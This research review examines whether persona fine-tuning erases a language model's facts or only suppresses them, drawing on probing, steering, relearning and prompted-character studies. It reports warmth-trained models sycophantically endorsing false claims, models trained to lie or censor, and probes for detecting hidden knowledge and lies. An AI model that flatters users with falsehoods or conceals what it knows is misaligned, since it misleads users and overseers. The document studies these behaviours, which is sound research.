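# Does persona fine-tuning erase factual knowledge or only suppress its expression?

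## What persona fine-tuning changes, and why facts might survive it

Persona fine-tuning is further training that gives a language model a lasting character, tone or role. Companies use it to make chatbots friendlier or to build companion apps, and researchers use it to make a model speak as a figure such as Charles Darwin. Afterwards the model often gives wrong answers to questions it used to get right. It is an open question whether the model has lost the facts behind its old answers or still has them but answers differently. This matters to anyone who wants models to be honest, because the two problems need different fixes.

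Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer. The study's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), compares some of the answers. In one example, a user asks whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945 and adds that they think he did. The original model answers that he didn't, and that he and Eva Braun killed themselves in his Berlin bunker on April 30. The warm version replies that many people believe he escaped and that declassified US documents have supported the idea. The effect also appears when the user gives no opinion. When asked whether the Apollo landings were real, the original model answers with a plain yes, while the warm version replies that opinions differ.

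To create the training data, Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its meaning or factual accuracy.

A wrong answer after persona fine-tuning has three possible explanations. Erasure means that training removed the fact from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so no prompt, readout of the model's internal state or brief retraining on unrelated data brings it back. Suppression means that the weights still hold the fact and the model can still use it internally, but it doesn't reach the answer. Belief change means that the model now represents a different claim as true and produces arguments for it and conclusions from it. All three can produce the same wrong answer, so telling them apart takes tests that do more than mark answers right or wrong.

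### From text to activations

Current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, so the vector for "it" can take in information about what "it" refers to. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the vector at each position separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector they received, so later layers work on an accumulating sum.

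These vectors, one for each token at each layer, are the model's activations. After the final layer, the model compares the last token's activation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more likely that token is to come next.

Once training ends, a model's weights stay the same for every text, but the model computes new activations for each one. Erasure is a claim about the weights, while suppression is a claim about what happens to the activations after the model looks up a fact and before it produces a word.

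### Where a fact sits

Much of the evidence on where models store facts points to their MLP layers. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) traces this idea to Geva et al. (2021), who described MLP layers as key-value memories. In this account, a pattern in the activations (the key) triggers an output (the value) that makes certain next words more likely.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, write this down in simplified form. Let k(Milan) be the activation that represents Milan, and u(Italy) the output vector for "Italy". The store is a single matrix W, the sum over all facts of u(answer) k(subject)ᵀ. To look up Milan's country, the model computes W k(Milan) and checks which country's output vector matches the result best:

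score(Italy | Milan) = u(Italy)ᵀ W k(Milan)

Looking up Milan also returns a little of what is stored under Turin and Madrid, because their keys aren't at right angles to one another. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this leakage cross-talk. It defines the margin as the amount by which the right answer outscores a rival, and counts a set of facts as stored if every margin is above zero.

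They also found that a network can store a fact in this sense and still fail to output it, even if the network has no persona. They trained a small transformer block, froze it, and inserted fact-storing MLPs of increasing width. The MLP stored the whole fact set as soon as the smallest margin passed zero, but the block's accuracy lagged until the margin was well above zero, because the key the MLP received from attention was slightly noisy.

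Large models show a similar gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the answer. It counted a fact as known only if the model also correctly answered four separate questions about it, two of which gave the object and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning the frontier models could not recall 25–33%. Requiring four correct answers is strict, and a looser standard would shrink the gap. Still, even before persona training, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

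### What the training alters

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. For each token of an example, the training program computes the probability the model assigned to that token and adjusts the weights to raise it. The procedure is the same for style and content, whether the tokens come from "let's dive into this together" or "April 30, 1945".

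Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and Ibrahim and colleagues trained GPT-4o this way through OpenAI's service. For their four open models, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes an original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose scaled product is added to it. At rank 8, the setting in the warmth study, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which itself contains 16.8 million. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used rank 64 and only 300 in-character answers for each historical persona.

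A LoRA-tuned model runs on the sum of the original weights W and the adapter's update BA. Because BA can cancel part of W, LoRA could erase a fact from this combined model, even though the original weights remain on disk and deleting the adapter restores the old model. Whether a fact was erased therefore depends on whether the combined model still has it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from comparisons. Each training item has a prompt, a preferred answer and a dispreferred one. As *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) puts the contrast, SFT raises the likelihood of good examples without explicitly setting them against bad ones, and DPO adds that contrast. It widens this gap, where p is the model in training and p₀ a frozen copy, usually the model from before training:

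log [p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − log [p(dispreferred) / p₀(dispreferred)]

The frozen copy discourages the model from drifting far from where it started. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO's whole effect as adding one fixed direction to the model's activations. If this were exact, preference training would leave the stored facts intact and shift only what the model outputs. But the underlying identity is exact only at the first token where the two answers differ, so this account of DPO is only suggestive.

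Some persona methods combine DPO and SFT. Open Character Training (OCT) starts from a written constitution for the character. It uses DPO to favour answers that follow the constitution over the model's own off-character answers, then applies SFT on self-descriptions written as the character.

### Reading activations and pushing on them

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to sort true statements from false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues built theirs from 800 true and 800 false statements. They ran each statement through the model, recorded the activation at its last token, and fitted a weighted sum of the activation's numbers that is high for true statements and low for false ones. The weights define a truth direction in activation space. To compare models, they rescaled the sums into scores that average 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones.

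If a persona-trained model asserts that Hitler reached Argentina, a probe score still near 0 for that claim is evidence of suppression, while a score near 1 is evidence of belief change. However, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with truth, such as how plausible a sentence sounds. It can also find information in the activations that the model never uses when it answers.

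Steering deals with the second weakness. The experimenter adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs and observes how the output changes. If steering along the truth direction changes the answers, the model's computation depends on that direction, or at least on something close to it. Steering also works on character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, steered three open models away from their default assistant character and found that the models took on other roles more readily. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

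### Characters the model can already play

The main reason to expect suppression comes from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. People of every kind wrote that text, which includes flat-Earthers' forum posts as well as astronomy textbooks. To predict it well, the model has to learn both answers about the Earth's shape, along with cues for which one fits.

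Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. On this account, training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version, which they consider somewhat too strong, fine-tuning is statistical conditioning, in which the examples serve as evidence about which character is speaking and the model's probabilities change accordingly.

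In one of their illustrations, a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states. Persona selection would explain this, because the bird names suggest a nineteenth-century speaker and 38 was once the correct number. It would be very odd if training on bird names had erased the fact that there are now fifty. Warmth may work in a similar way. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, since people soften hard truths to spare one another. Training on warm replies could therefore lead the model to adopt the persona of someone who lets errors pass.

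Marks and his co-authors also consider a story in which a character claims that water boils at 50°C. The story's writer may know the claim is false and want the character to be wrong, or may share the mistake. Suppression corresponds to the first case. The second corresponds to a model that has lost the fact or come to represent a different claim as true, though the character's line is the same in both cases.

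Some evidence from models' activations suggests that they represent characters before persona training. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70% of the variation among roles. The largest dimension ran from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones, with the default assistant near the assistant-like end. For Gemma 2 27B, they also analysed the version that had only been pretrained and found nearly identical main dimensions. They conclude that later training steers a model towards one region of this space but "only loosely tethers" it there.

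Fact storage looks stable too. Du and colleagues ran a false statement through a model, swapped in single activations from a matching true one, and mapped which swaps moved the model's verdict from "false" towards "true". For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps before and after ordinary chat training had a correlation of at least 0.979 on all seven sets of statements. But the maps only show where the model handles facts, and some of the facts could change while their location stays the same.

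Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They cite small models that seem to have learned chess from scratch during fine-tuning, which persona selection alone would not explain. Persona selection also leaves room for belief change, because "refining" the Assistant includes refining its beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues distinguish selecting a persona from reshaping a worldview. In their experiments on historical characters, the training method determined how far a model moved from the first towards the second.

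### Weights that many facts share

There is reason to expect new facts to damage old ones, because both go into the same matrix. In the model of Kaplan and colleagues, one training step on a new fact shifts the score of an old answer by the product of a term that depends on the answers and the overlap between the two subjects' keys. If a model is taught that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece, its answer for Milan also moves a little towards Greece, because the keys for two Italian-sounding cities point in similar directions. After enough such steps, Greece scores higher than Italy as the answer for Milan.

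Experiments support this. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other facts it had previously recalled well. Accuracy on those other facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the new facts were left out of training, accuracy stayed around 96%. Training the model on a million invented places with city-like names lowered its accuracy on real cities by 39 points, but the loss never exceeded 4 points when random identifiers replaced the names.

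LoRA gave little protection at any rank tested. Training only the attention layers did give protection, but the model then learned almost none of the new facts.

How far this applies to personas depends on the persona data. Warm rewrites of existing replies add few new facts, so this mechanism should do little harm. Four of the five warm models in the Oxford study scored about as well as before on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A Victorian naturalist persona is riskier because its answers may introduce new claims closely related to facts the model has already learned. Ordinary instruction data fell in between. After a model was trained on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, its accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level.

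Even a real drop of this kind does not necessarily mean that facts were erased. Kaplan and colleagues allow that interference may disrupt retrieval of a fact without removing it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes small transformers in which fine-tuning shifted all the old representations together, hiding the old facts without destroying them.

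## How to tell suppression from forgetting and from changed belief

When a model that used to answer a question correctly answers it wrongly after persona fine-tuning, five kinds of test help distinguish erasure, suppression and belief change. A researcher can ask the question in another context, read the model's activations, steer them, retrain the model briefly on other facts, or challenge the wrong answer and ask what follows from it. The table lists the predicted results.

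| Test | Erasure | Suppression | Belief change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in another context or without the persona | Right answers are no more common than guessing would make them | The right answer returns in at least some contexts | The new claim turns up in most contexts, including ones unrelated to the persona |
| Read the activations | A probe can't tell the right answer from plausible wrong ones | A probe still ranks the right answer first | A probe ranks the new claim above the right answer |
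| Steer the activations | Tone or confidence changes, but the right answer doesn't appear | The right answer appears | The new claim survives when steering weakens the persona |
| Retrain briefly on other facts | The tested facts stay lost | The tested facts return | The new claim survives, unless the weights still hold the old fact as well |
| Challenge the claim or ask what follows from it | The model gives way but can't supply the right answer | The model gives way and supplies the right answer, or reasons from it | The model defends the new claim and reasons from it |

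A real model can show a mixture of suppression, forgetting and changed belief. In the small transformers studied in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on them, and then slowly declined. A test when recall was lowest would have counted as lost some facts that the model could recall later in the same training run.

Suppression also includes both lying and answering by reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model fine-tuned to claim the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might have learned the answer as a reflex, without representing it as false. A lie and a reflex both count as suppression if the model can still use the true fact elsewhere, but a probe that reads the activations during the answer might detect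 only the lie.

### What each result rules out

If the right answer returns in even one other context, that is strong evidence against erasure. Calderon and colleagues excluded step-by-step reasoning from their test for encoded facts because a model that reasons can work out an answer from other things it knows. A correct answer that a persona model reaches only by reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that it stored the fact than one it gives directly. However, reasoning also recovered 40–65% of the facts that their models had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

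A model may state a suppressed fact in only some of its answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied open models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones. True answers became more common when the researchers dropped the chat format, put truthful answers to other questions in the prompt, or trained the model to be honest about unrelated topics. No technique eliminated all the false answers. A researcher who had tried only one weak prompt might have concluded that the models lacked the facts.

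A wrong answer that persists in every context fits all three explanations, so the next step is to examine the model's internal activations. If a probe trained on them still ranks the right answer first, that is evidence against both forgetting and changed belief, unless the probe is tracking something other than truth. Wording can skew a probe's results, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and that some false answers come from nearly the same internal process as true ones.

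In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from a model's activations on a question, whether that model would answer correctly. Probes on a different model's activations usually did about as well, because two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Among questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. A probe on an unrelated model is therefore a useful control. If it scores as well as a probe on the persona model, the latter's score may reflect how easy the questions are.

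Erasure and belief change should also make a probe fail in different ways. Suppose a probe scores the right answer against the persona's answer across many questions. The right answer should score higher about half the time if the facts are gone, but much less than half the time if the model has adopted the persona's view. The persona's answer may also score higher because it is the more plausible mistake, so the comparison needs a second set of falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues used false claims that the historical figure would have rejected, on the same topics. If the shift is limited to claims the figure would have accepted, it can't be a general loss of the distinction between true and false, although the probe could still be tracking what the character would say.

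Restoring answers to open-ended questions by steering is good evidence that the model still stores them. A single direction computed from unrelated statements can't contain the dates and names that answer hundreds of questions, so if adding it brings those answers back, they must have come from the model. Yes/no questions are less reliable because, if the right answer is always "no", any push towards "no" will look like recovered knowledge. The test set therefore needs as many questions whose right answer is "yes" as questions whose right answer is "no".

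Retraining on other facts is also better at ruling out erasure than at separating suppression from changed belief. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tried to remove facts by training a model on wrong answers, among other methods. Brief retraining on other facts still brought back most of the right answers, so a model can apparently learn something false while its weights still contain the correct fact.

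A model can reason from a false claim without believing it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared models prompted to accept a false claim with models trained on many documents that treated the claim as true. Both groups used the claim in later tasks, but the prompted models often dropped it in debate. Resistance to challenge is therefore better evidence of belief than use of the claim, though a model trained well enough to play a role would also defend the claim under questioning. The evidence for changed belief is strongest when the model defends the claim outside the persona and a probe of its activations also classifies the claim as true.

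### Hidden knowledge

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful definition of a gap between what a model stores and what it expresses. It starts with a list of right and wrong candidate answers to a question, and a scoring function that gives each candidate a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that function, is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. A share of 1 means every right answer outscores every wrong one.

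External scoring functions use only the probabilities the model assigns to output tokens. The researchers tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. Internal functions can also use the model's intermediate computations. The researchers used a linear probe on the activations for a question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal function ranks answers better than every external one, by a margin too large to be chance.

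One test question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Two of the six candidate answers are right and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scored higher in three pairs using the probability of generating the answer, in two using the length-adjusted probability, in five using the "True" score, and in all eight using the probe.

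Gekhman and his co-authors ran this comparison on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it hadn't come up. The probe scored higher than the best external function for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. With a 40% gap, an external score of 0.50 would mean an internal score of 0.70. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

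The definition requires the probe to outperform every possible external function, and nobody can test them all. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better prompt may be enough to elicit some knowledge that looks hidden.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" separated them with an AUROC of 0.89. The score for "yes" was always higher, but its lead tended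 to be larger when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger lead before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

That objection is weaker against the 40% figure than it may seem. A constant lean towards one answer doesn't change how a score ranks candidates, and Gekhman and his co-authors compared one set of rankings with another. The objection matters much more when a study compares a probe with plain answer accuracy. Training a chatbot to be agreeable could lower its cut-off for saying "yes" and cause many new errors, even if its output scores still separated true from false. This would be shallow suppression, which a researcher could detect from the output scores without examining the model's internals.

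### Comparing the gap before and after training

None of these models had been fine-tuned on a persona. Villuri and colleagues found the lean towards "yes" even in a version of their small model that had only been pretrained. A gap between a persona model's activations and its answers therefore proves little by itself, because the model may have had the same gap before fine-tuning.

Let E be the percentage of questions the model answers correctly, and K the percentage for which an internal readout picks the right answer. Write E₀ and K₀ for the values before persona training, and E₁ and K₁ for the values after. Then

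E₀ − E₁ = (K₀ − K₁) + [(K₁ − E₁) − (K₀ − E₀)]

The drop in answer accuracy equals the drop in what the readout can find plus the growth in the gap between the readout and the answers. The equation always holds because the K terms on the right cancel. It splits the loss into two parts that need different explanations.

Here are two cases with invented numbers:

| | E before → after | K before → after | Fall in K | Gap before → after | Growth of gap |
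|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly suppression | 60 → 45 | 70 → 69 | 1 | 10 → 24 | 14 |
| Mostly loss to the readout | 60 → 45 | 70 → 56 | 14 | 10 → 11 | 1 |

An accuracy test would show the same 15-point fall for both models. When K drops only from 70 to 69, 14 of those points come from facts that the readout still recovers but the answers no longer contain. When K drops to 56, the readout has lost 14 points, almost as much as the answers. A researcher who tested this second model only after fine-tuning would see an 11-point gap between the readout and the answers and might report that the persona suppressed facts, although 10 of those points were there before fine-tuning.

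K can fall because the facts were erased, because the model's beliefs changed, or because fine-tuning moved the truth direction and an old probe no longer fits. Under belief change, the readout shifts to the persona's claims, so belief change is more likely if the wrong answers match the persona's opinions. If the wrong answers are scattered, the facts may be gone or the probe may be failing.

E and K must also be measured with the same questions and a fixed list of candidate answers. Gekhman and colleagues found that their three models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Taking the answer the probe ranked highest out of 1,000 sampled answers raised this by 2.5 points, to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the list whenever sampling had missed it raised it by 10.8 points, to 32.0%. If a researcher sampled fresh candidates from the persona model, K could therefore fall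 simply because the right answer was no longer on the list.

K is an average, so it stays level if the readout loses ten facts and gains ten others. It is better to track each fact separately, using only facts the model reliably knew at the start. Some initially correct answers are lucky guesses, which can look like forgetting when the model is retested, even without training in between. Kaplan and colleagues dealt with this by asking each question with several random sets of example questions and counting a fact as highly known only if the model answered correctly every time.

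### Why recovery proves more than failure

Recovering a fact once is enough to refute a claim that it was erased, but failing to recover it, however many times, doesn't prove erasure, because a better method might have worked.

Deeb and Roger state the standard for removal mathematically. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights of the original model and U(θ) the weights after the training that should remove the fact. The training has removed it only if

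I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead, the final weights would not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so researchers attack the model and see what comes out. If an attack recovers many facts, the weights must still have held information about them. If it recovers few, the weights probably hold little, but this is a much weaker inference.

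Probes can fail even when the knowledge survives. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes did badly on models treated with RMU, a method that disturbs activations on chosen topics, yet carefully designed prompts still extracted the facts. A probe reads what a model computes for a particular text, and the weights can hold a fact that isn't used in that computation. Retraining can also miss surviving knowledge. If each fact were hidden in a different place, unlocking some would not unlock the rest.

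A method's failure to recover knowledge is more informative if the method has worked on a model known to retain the knowledge. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by training only its early layers, then trained only its later layers to stop giving them, so the early layers still held the birthdays. Retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others from 35% to 83%. If a method passes this kind of test but recovers nothing from a persona model, erasure becomes more plausible.

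An internal readout can show that a fact is present in a model. Calling the fact hidden also means that no measure of the model's outputs would find it, and a single prompt that elicits the fact would refute that.

### Keeping the tested facts apart

Recovering a fact is evidence that the model retained it only if the recovery method didn't supply it. A probe has adjustable weights, so it can memorise facts. If its training examples include "Volvo Buses makes the Volvo B58", its later success on that question may come from this training rather than from information stored in the model. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed from the probe's training set any question that also appeared in the test. If Ann and Ben are married to each other, the answer to "Who is Ann married to?" also reveals the answer to "Who is Ben married to?", so for marriage questions they also ensured that nobody asked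 about in one set was an answer in the other.

A subtler risk with persona models is that a probe may score well on new examples by reversing the character's views. For instance, a probe trained on a Victorian naturalist's disputed opinions, with modern verdicts as labels, could learn that whatever the character asserts on these topics is false. Researchers can avoid this by training the probe on facts that the character and modern science agree on.

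Deeb and Roger split the facts at random into a set T, which they retrained on, and a set V, which they only tested. Training on T may undo a general habit of withholding answers, but it shouldn't teach anything about V. To check this for the invented birthdays, they ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

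*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies the same logic to real content. A model trained without that content should not "recover" it when fine-tuned on harmless data. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) also checks the weights. In its small networks, the weights moved back along the path they had taken during erasure, so random drift is unlikely to have caused the recovery.

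A random split isn't enough if the facts resemble one another. Because of the interference Kaplan and colleagues describe, retraining a model on the fact that Turin is in Italy would also push its answer about Milan towards Italy, even if persona training had erased everything it knew about Milan. Birth years or spouses' names are safer test facts, because learning the answer for one person gives almost no help with the answer for another.

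## Characters set by a prompt, where nothing can be erased

Sturgeon and colleagues note that a model prompted to play Charles Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA. Without the prompt, the same model can explain what DNA is. The prompt changed the model's activations but not its weights, so it could not have erased anything the model had stored about DNA. Prompted characters are therefore a control case for persona fine-tuning. If a prompt alone can produce a certain kind of wrong answer, that kind of answer is not evidence of erasure.

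The control can also reveal faulty tests, since any test that shows a fact as gone from a model that has only received a prompt must be wrong. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) found this weakness in benchmarks for unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge. Simple instructions and filters did surprisingly well on these benchmarks. On a task that required appearing to know nothing about Harry Potter, GPT-4 with an instruction outperformed all the Llama 2 models, including the fine-tuned ones. If a model can pass a benchmark with only an instruction, passing can't show that knowledge has been removed from the weights.

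### Facts that disappear and come back

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, collected 900 wars, battles and other events from the thirteenth century onwards, keeping only those the model could date correctly. They then told the model to act as if its knowledge ended in or before the year of the event, and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. Llama 3.3 70B, which had dated all of these events correctly, gave the required "no" 72% of the time. This rate rose to about 90% when the model first restated its cutoff and then recalled something relevant from before it. How much a model withholds therefore depends partly on the wording of the prompt.

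Playing a character can also make a model give wrong answers when nobody asked it to withhold the right ones. Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, asked four models who was US president at various times. The models were always right when they weren't playing a character. When playing dead historical figures, Llama 3.1 8B was right in only 92% of the cases where it didn't decline to answer. Accuracy fell by about 8 points for both Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano, and very little for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy also fell when the characters were living public figures.

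Broader tests show similar losses. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), prompts that assigned an expert role lowered accuracy in all four subject areas of MMLU, though shorter prompts lowered it less. In *Playing Pretend* (2025), Basil, Shapiro and colleagues found that expert roles didn't reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions and that playing a layperson, a child or a toddler often reduced it.

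*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could supply a fact in one role after denying it in another. Six models played 40 real and fictional characters. Each model answered, in character, whether it knew of something outside the character's world, such as a modern invention or a present-day figure. In a separate run, it answered a multiple-choice question about the same thing that included an option to decline. GPT-4o correctly denied knowledge 91% of the time but declined the factual question only 19% of the time.

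For the present-day figures, the researchers then had each model play the figure and asked about the same facts. In this second role, five of the six models confirmed 78–100% of the correct answers that the first character had picked despite denying that it knew the figure. Qwen3-8B confirmed only about half, so some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

### Withheld facts still shape other answers

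A model can withhold a fact when asked for it directly and still use it to answer other questions. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted three models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. On direct questions about later changes, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. When the later event mattered only as a cause of something else, they switched about 19.2% of the time. A model whose knowledge supposedly ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, as scheduled. If it answers 2021, it is still using what it knows about the pandemic.

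Models trained to reason did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of them, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. But telling an ordinary model to think step by step can make it do worse. When Asai and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on a version of the same test, the share of correct answers under the cutoff fell from 51% to 25%. They suspect that writing out the reasoning reintroduces the later events.

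Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested whether knowledge that a prompted character shouldn't have affects its ratings, where no answer is right or wrong. Some researchers use such characters in place of survey respondents, including respondents who have never heard of the product. The team paired obscure real items with invented ones that looked similar, such as psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". They discarded any invented item that one of the tested models claimed to recognise. The same character then rated both items on a seven-point scale. If the character were completely ignorant of the real item and the pair were well matched, the two ratings should be equal on average.

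The characters rated the real item higher than its twin even when the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item. Across five commercial models and 88 items with a favourable record, the gap was 0.32 points (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41), and it was positive in every model and for 72 of the 88 items. Yet when the researchers asked characters with the same instruction whether they knew an item, none claimed to, in 96 questions to each of two models, so anyone relying on those answers would have concluded that the instruction worked.

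Items with an unfavourable record help show what is leaking. Their average gap was close to zero because two opposite effects cancelled out. Household chemicals and food additives, where the question bore directly on the documented problem, scored 0.36 points below their twins. Brands and civic organisations, where the question bore on the problem only indirectly, scored 0.44 points above theirs. The first result suggests that particular facts get through, such as a chemical's known hazard. The second looks more like a general preference for names the model has seen before. Lee and colleagues chose this grouping after seeing the overall result, so it is exploratory.

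The leak is also small compared with the difference for characters described as experts, who rated the favourable items at least 2.8 points above the unfavourable ones. The twins weren't perfectly matched either, so part of the gap may come from how the invented names look. The experiment is good evidence that telling a model to be ignorant doesn't make it rate real and invented items alike, but weaker evidence that stored facts cause the whole difference. The method could still be useful for fine-tuned characters. If one denied knowing a chemical but consistently rated it lower because of its documented hazard, the fact would probably still be in the weights.

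### Keeping back what the prompt contains

A model's failure to hold back a stored fact is hard to interpret if the model may never have had the fact. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) avoided this problem by putting the secret in the prompt. The curse of knowledge is psychologists' term for people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less.

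In the first study, someone says where an object is hidden in the presence of a game character who either doesn't know the language being spoken or is out of earshot. A companion then asks the character about it. Every scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang counted how often replies named the scene's own secret and subtracted how often they named the twin's, which cancels out guessing. A score of 100 means every reply leaked the secret, and 0 means no more leakage than chance.

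Eleven open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters averaged 67 points for speech in an unknown language and 72 for speech out of earshot. Gemma 4 31B, for example, had a character report "drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer" that the character could not have heard. The second study used simpler scenes and added two more kinds of secret. In its final set of scenes, the scores were:

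| What the character couldn't perceive | Leak above guessing (points) |
|---|---|
| Speech out of earshot | 75 |
| Private messages | 72 |
| Hidden actions | 61 |
| Speech in an unknown language | 36 |

The secrets also affected decisions. In the four models Zhang tested for this, changing the hidden place shifted the characters' choice of where to search by 49–63 points.

Most of these models could state the limits that their characters broke. When asked out of character whether the character understood the foreign speech, ten of the eleven models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. The leak was still 68 points in the scenes they got right. Nine models did as well when asked whether the character could hear. The other two, Phi-4 and Nemotron 3 Nano, often misread the scene, which explains part of their leakage.

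Six proprietary models did much better on the first study's main conditions. Five of them never leaked more than 9 points, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked up to 36. All six still shared what the character was allowed to know in about 99% of replies, so they weren't simply refusing to answer. But models that didn't leak in one format sometimes leaked in another. Gemma 4 31B's leakage rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0 to 21 after several format changes together.

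Zhang suggests that the models write as a storyteller who sees the whole scene. The models leaked almost as much when they wrote the character's line as the scene's author instead of in role. Replacing each secret with only what the character could observe stopped the leaks completely. This fix works for secrets in a prompt, but not for facts already in the model's weights.

Prompts that ask for a less able character often fail as well. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) told six models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil aged 10 or 11, who might make mistakes. The models scored 96–99%, while real pupils averaged 69%. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) replayed moments when simulated pupils had shown knowledge they were supposed to lack. In a subtraction exercise, GPT-5.3-chat showed such knowledge again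 in 62% of trials when given only the teacher's question, and in 70–90% when also given the preceding conversation. A search for suppressed facts should therefore include conversations as well as single questions.

### How deep a prompted character goes

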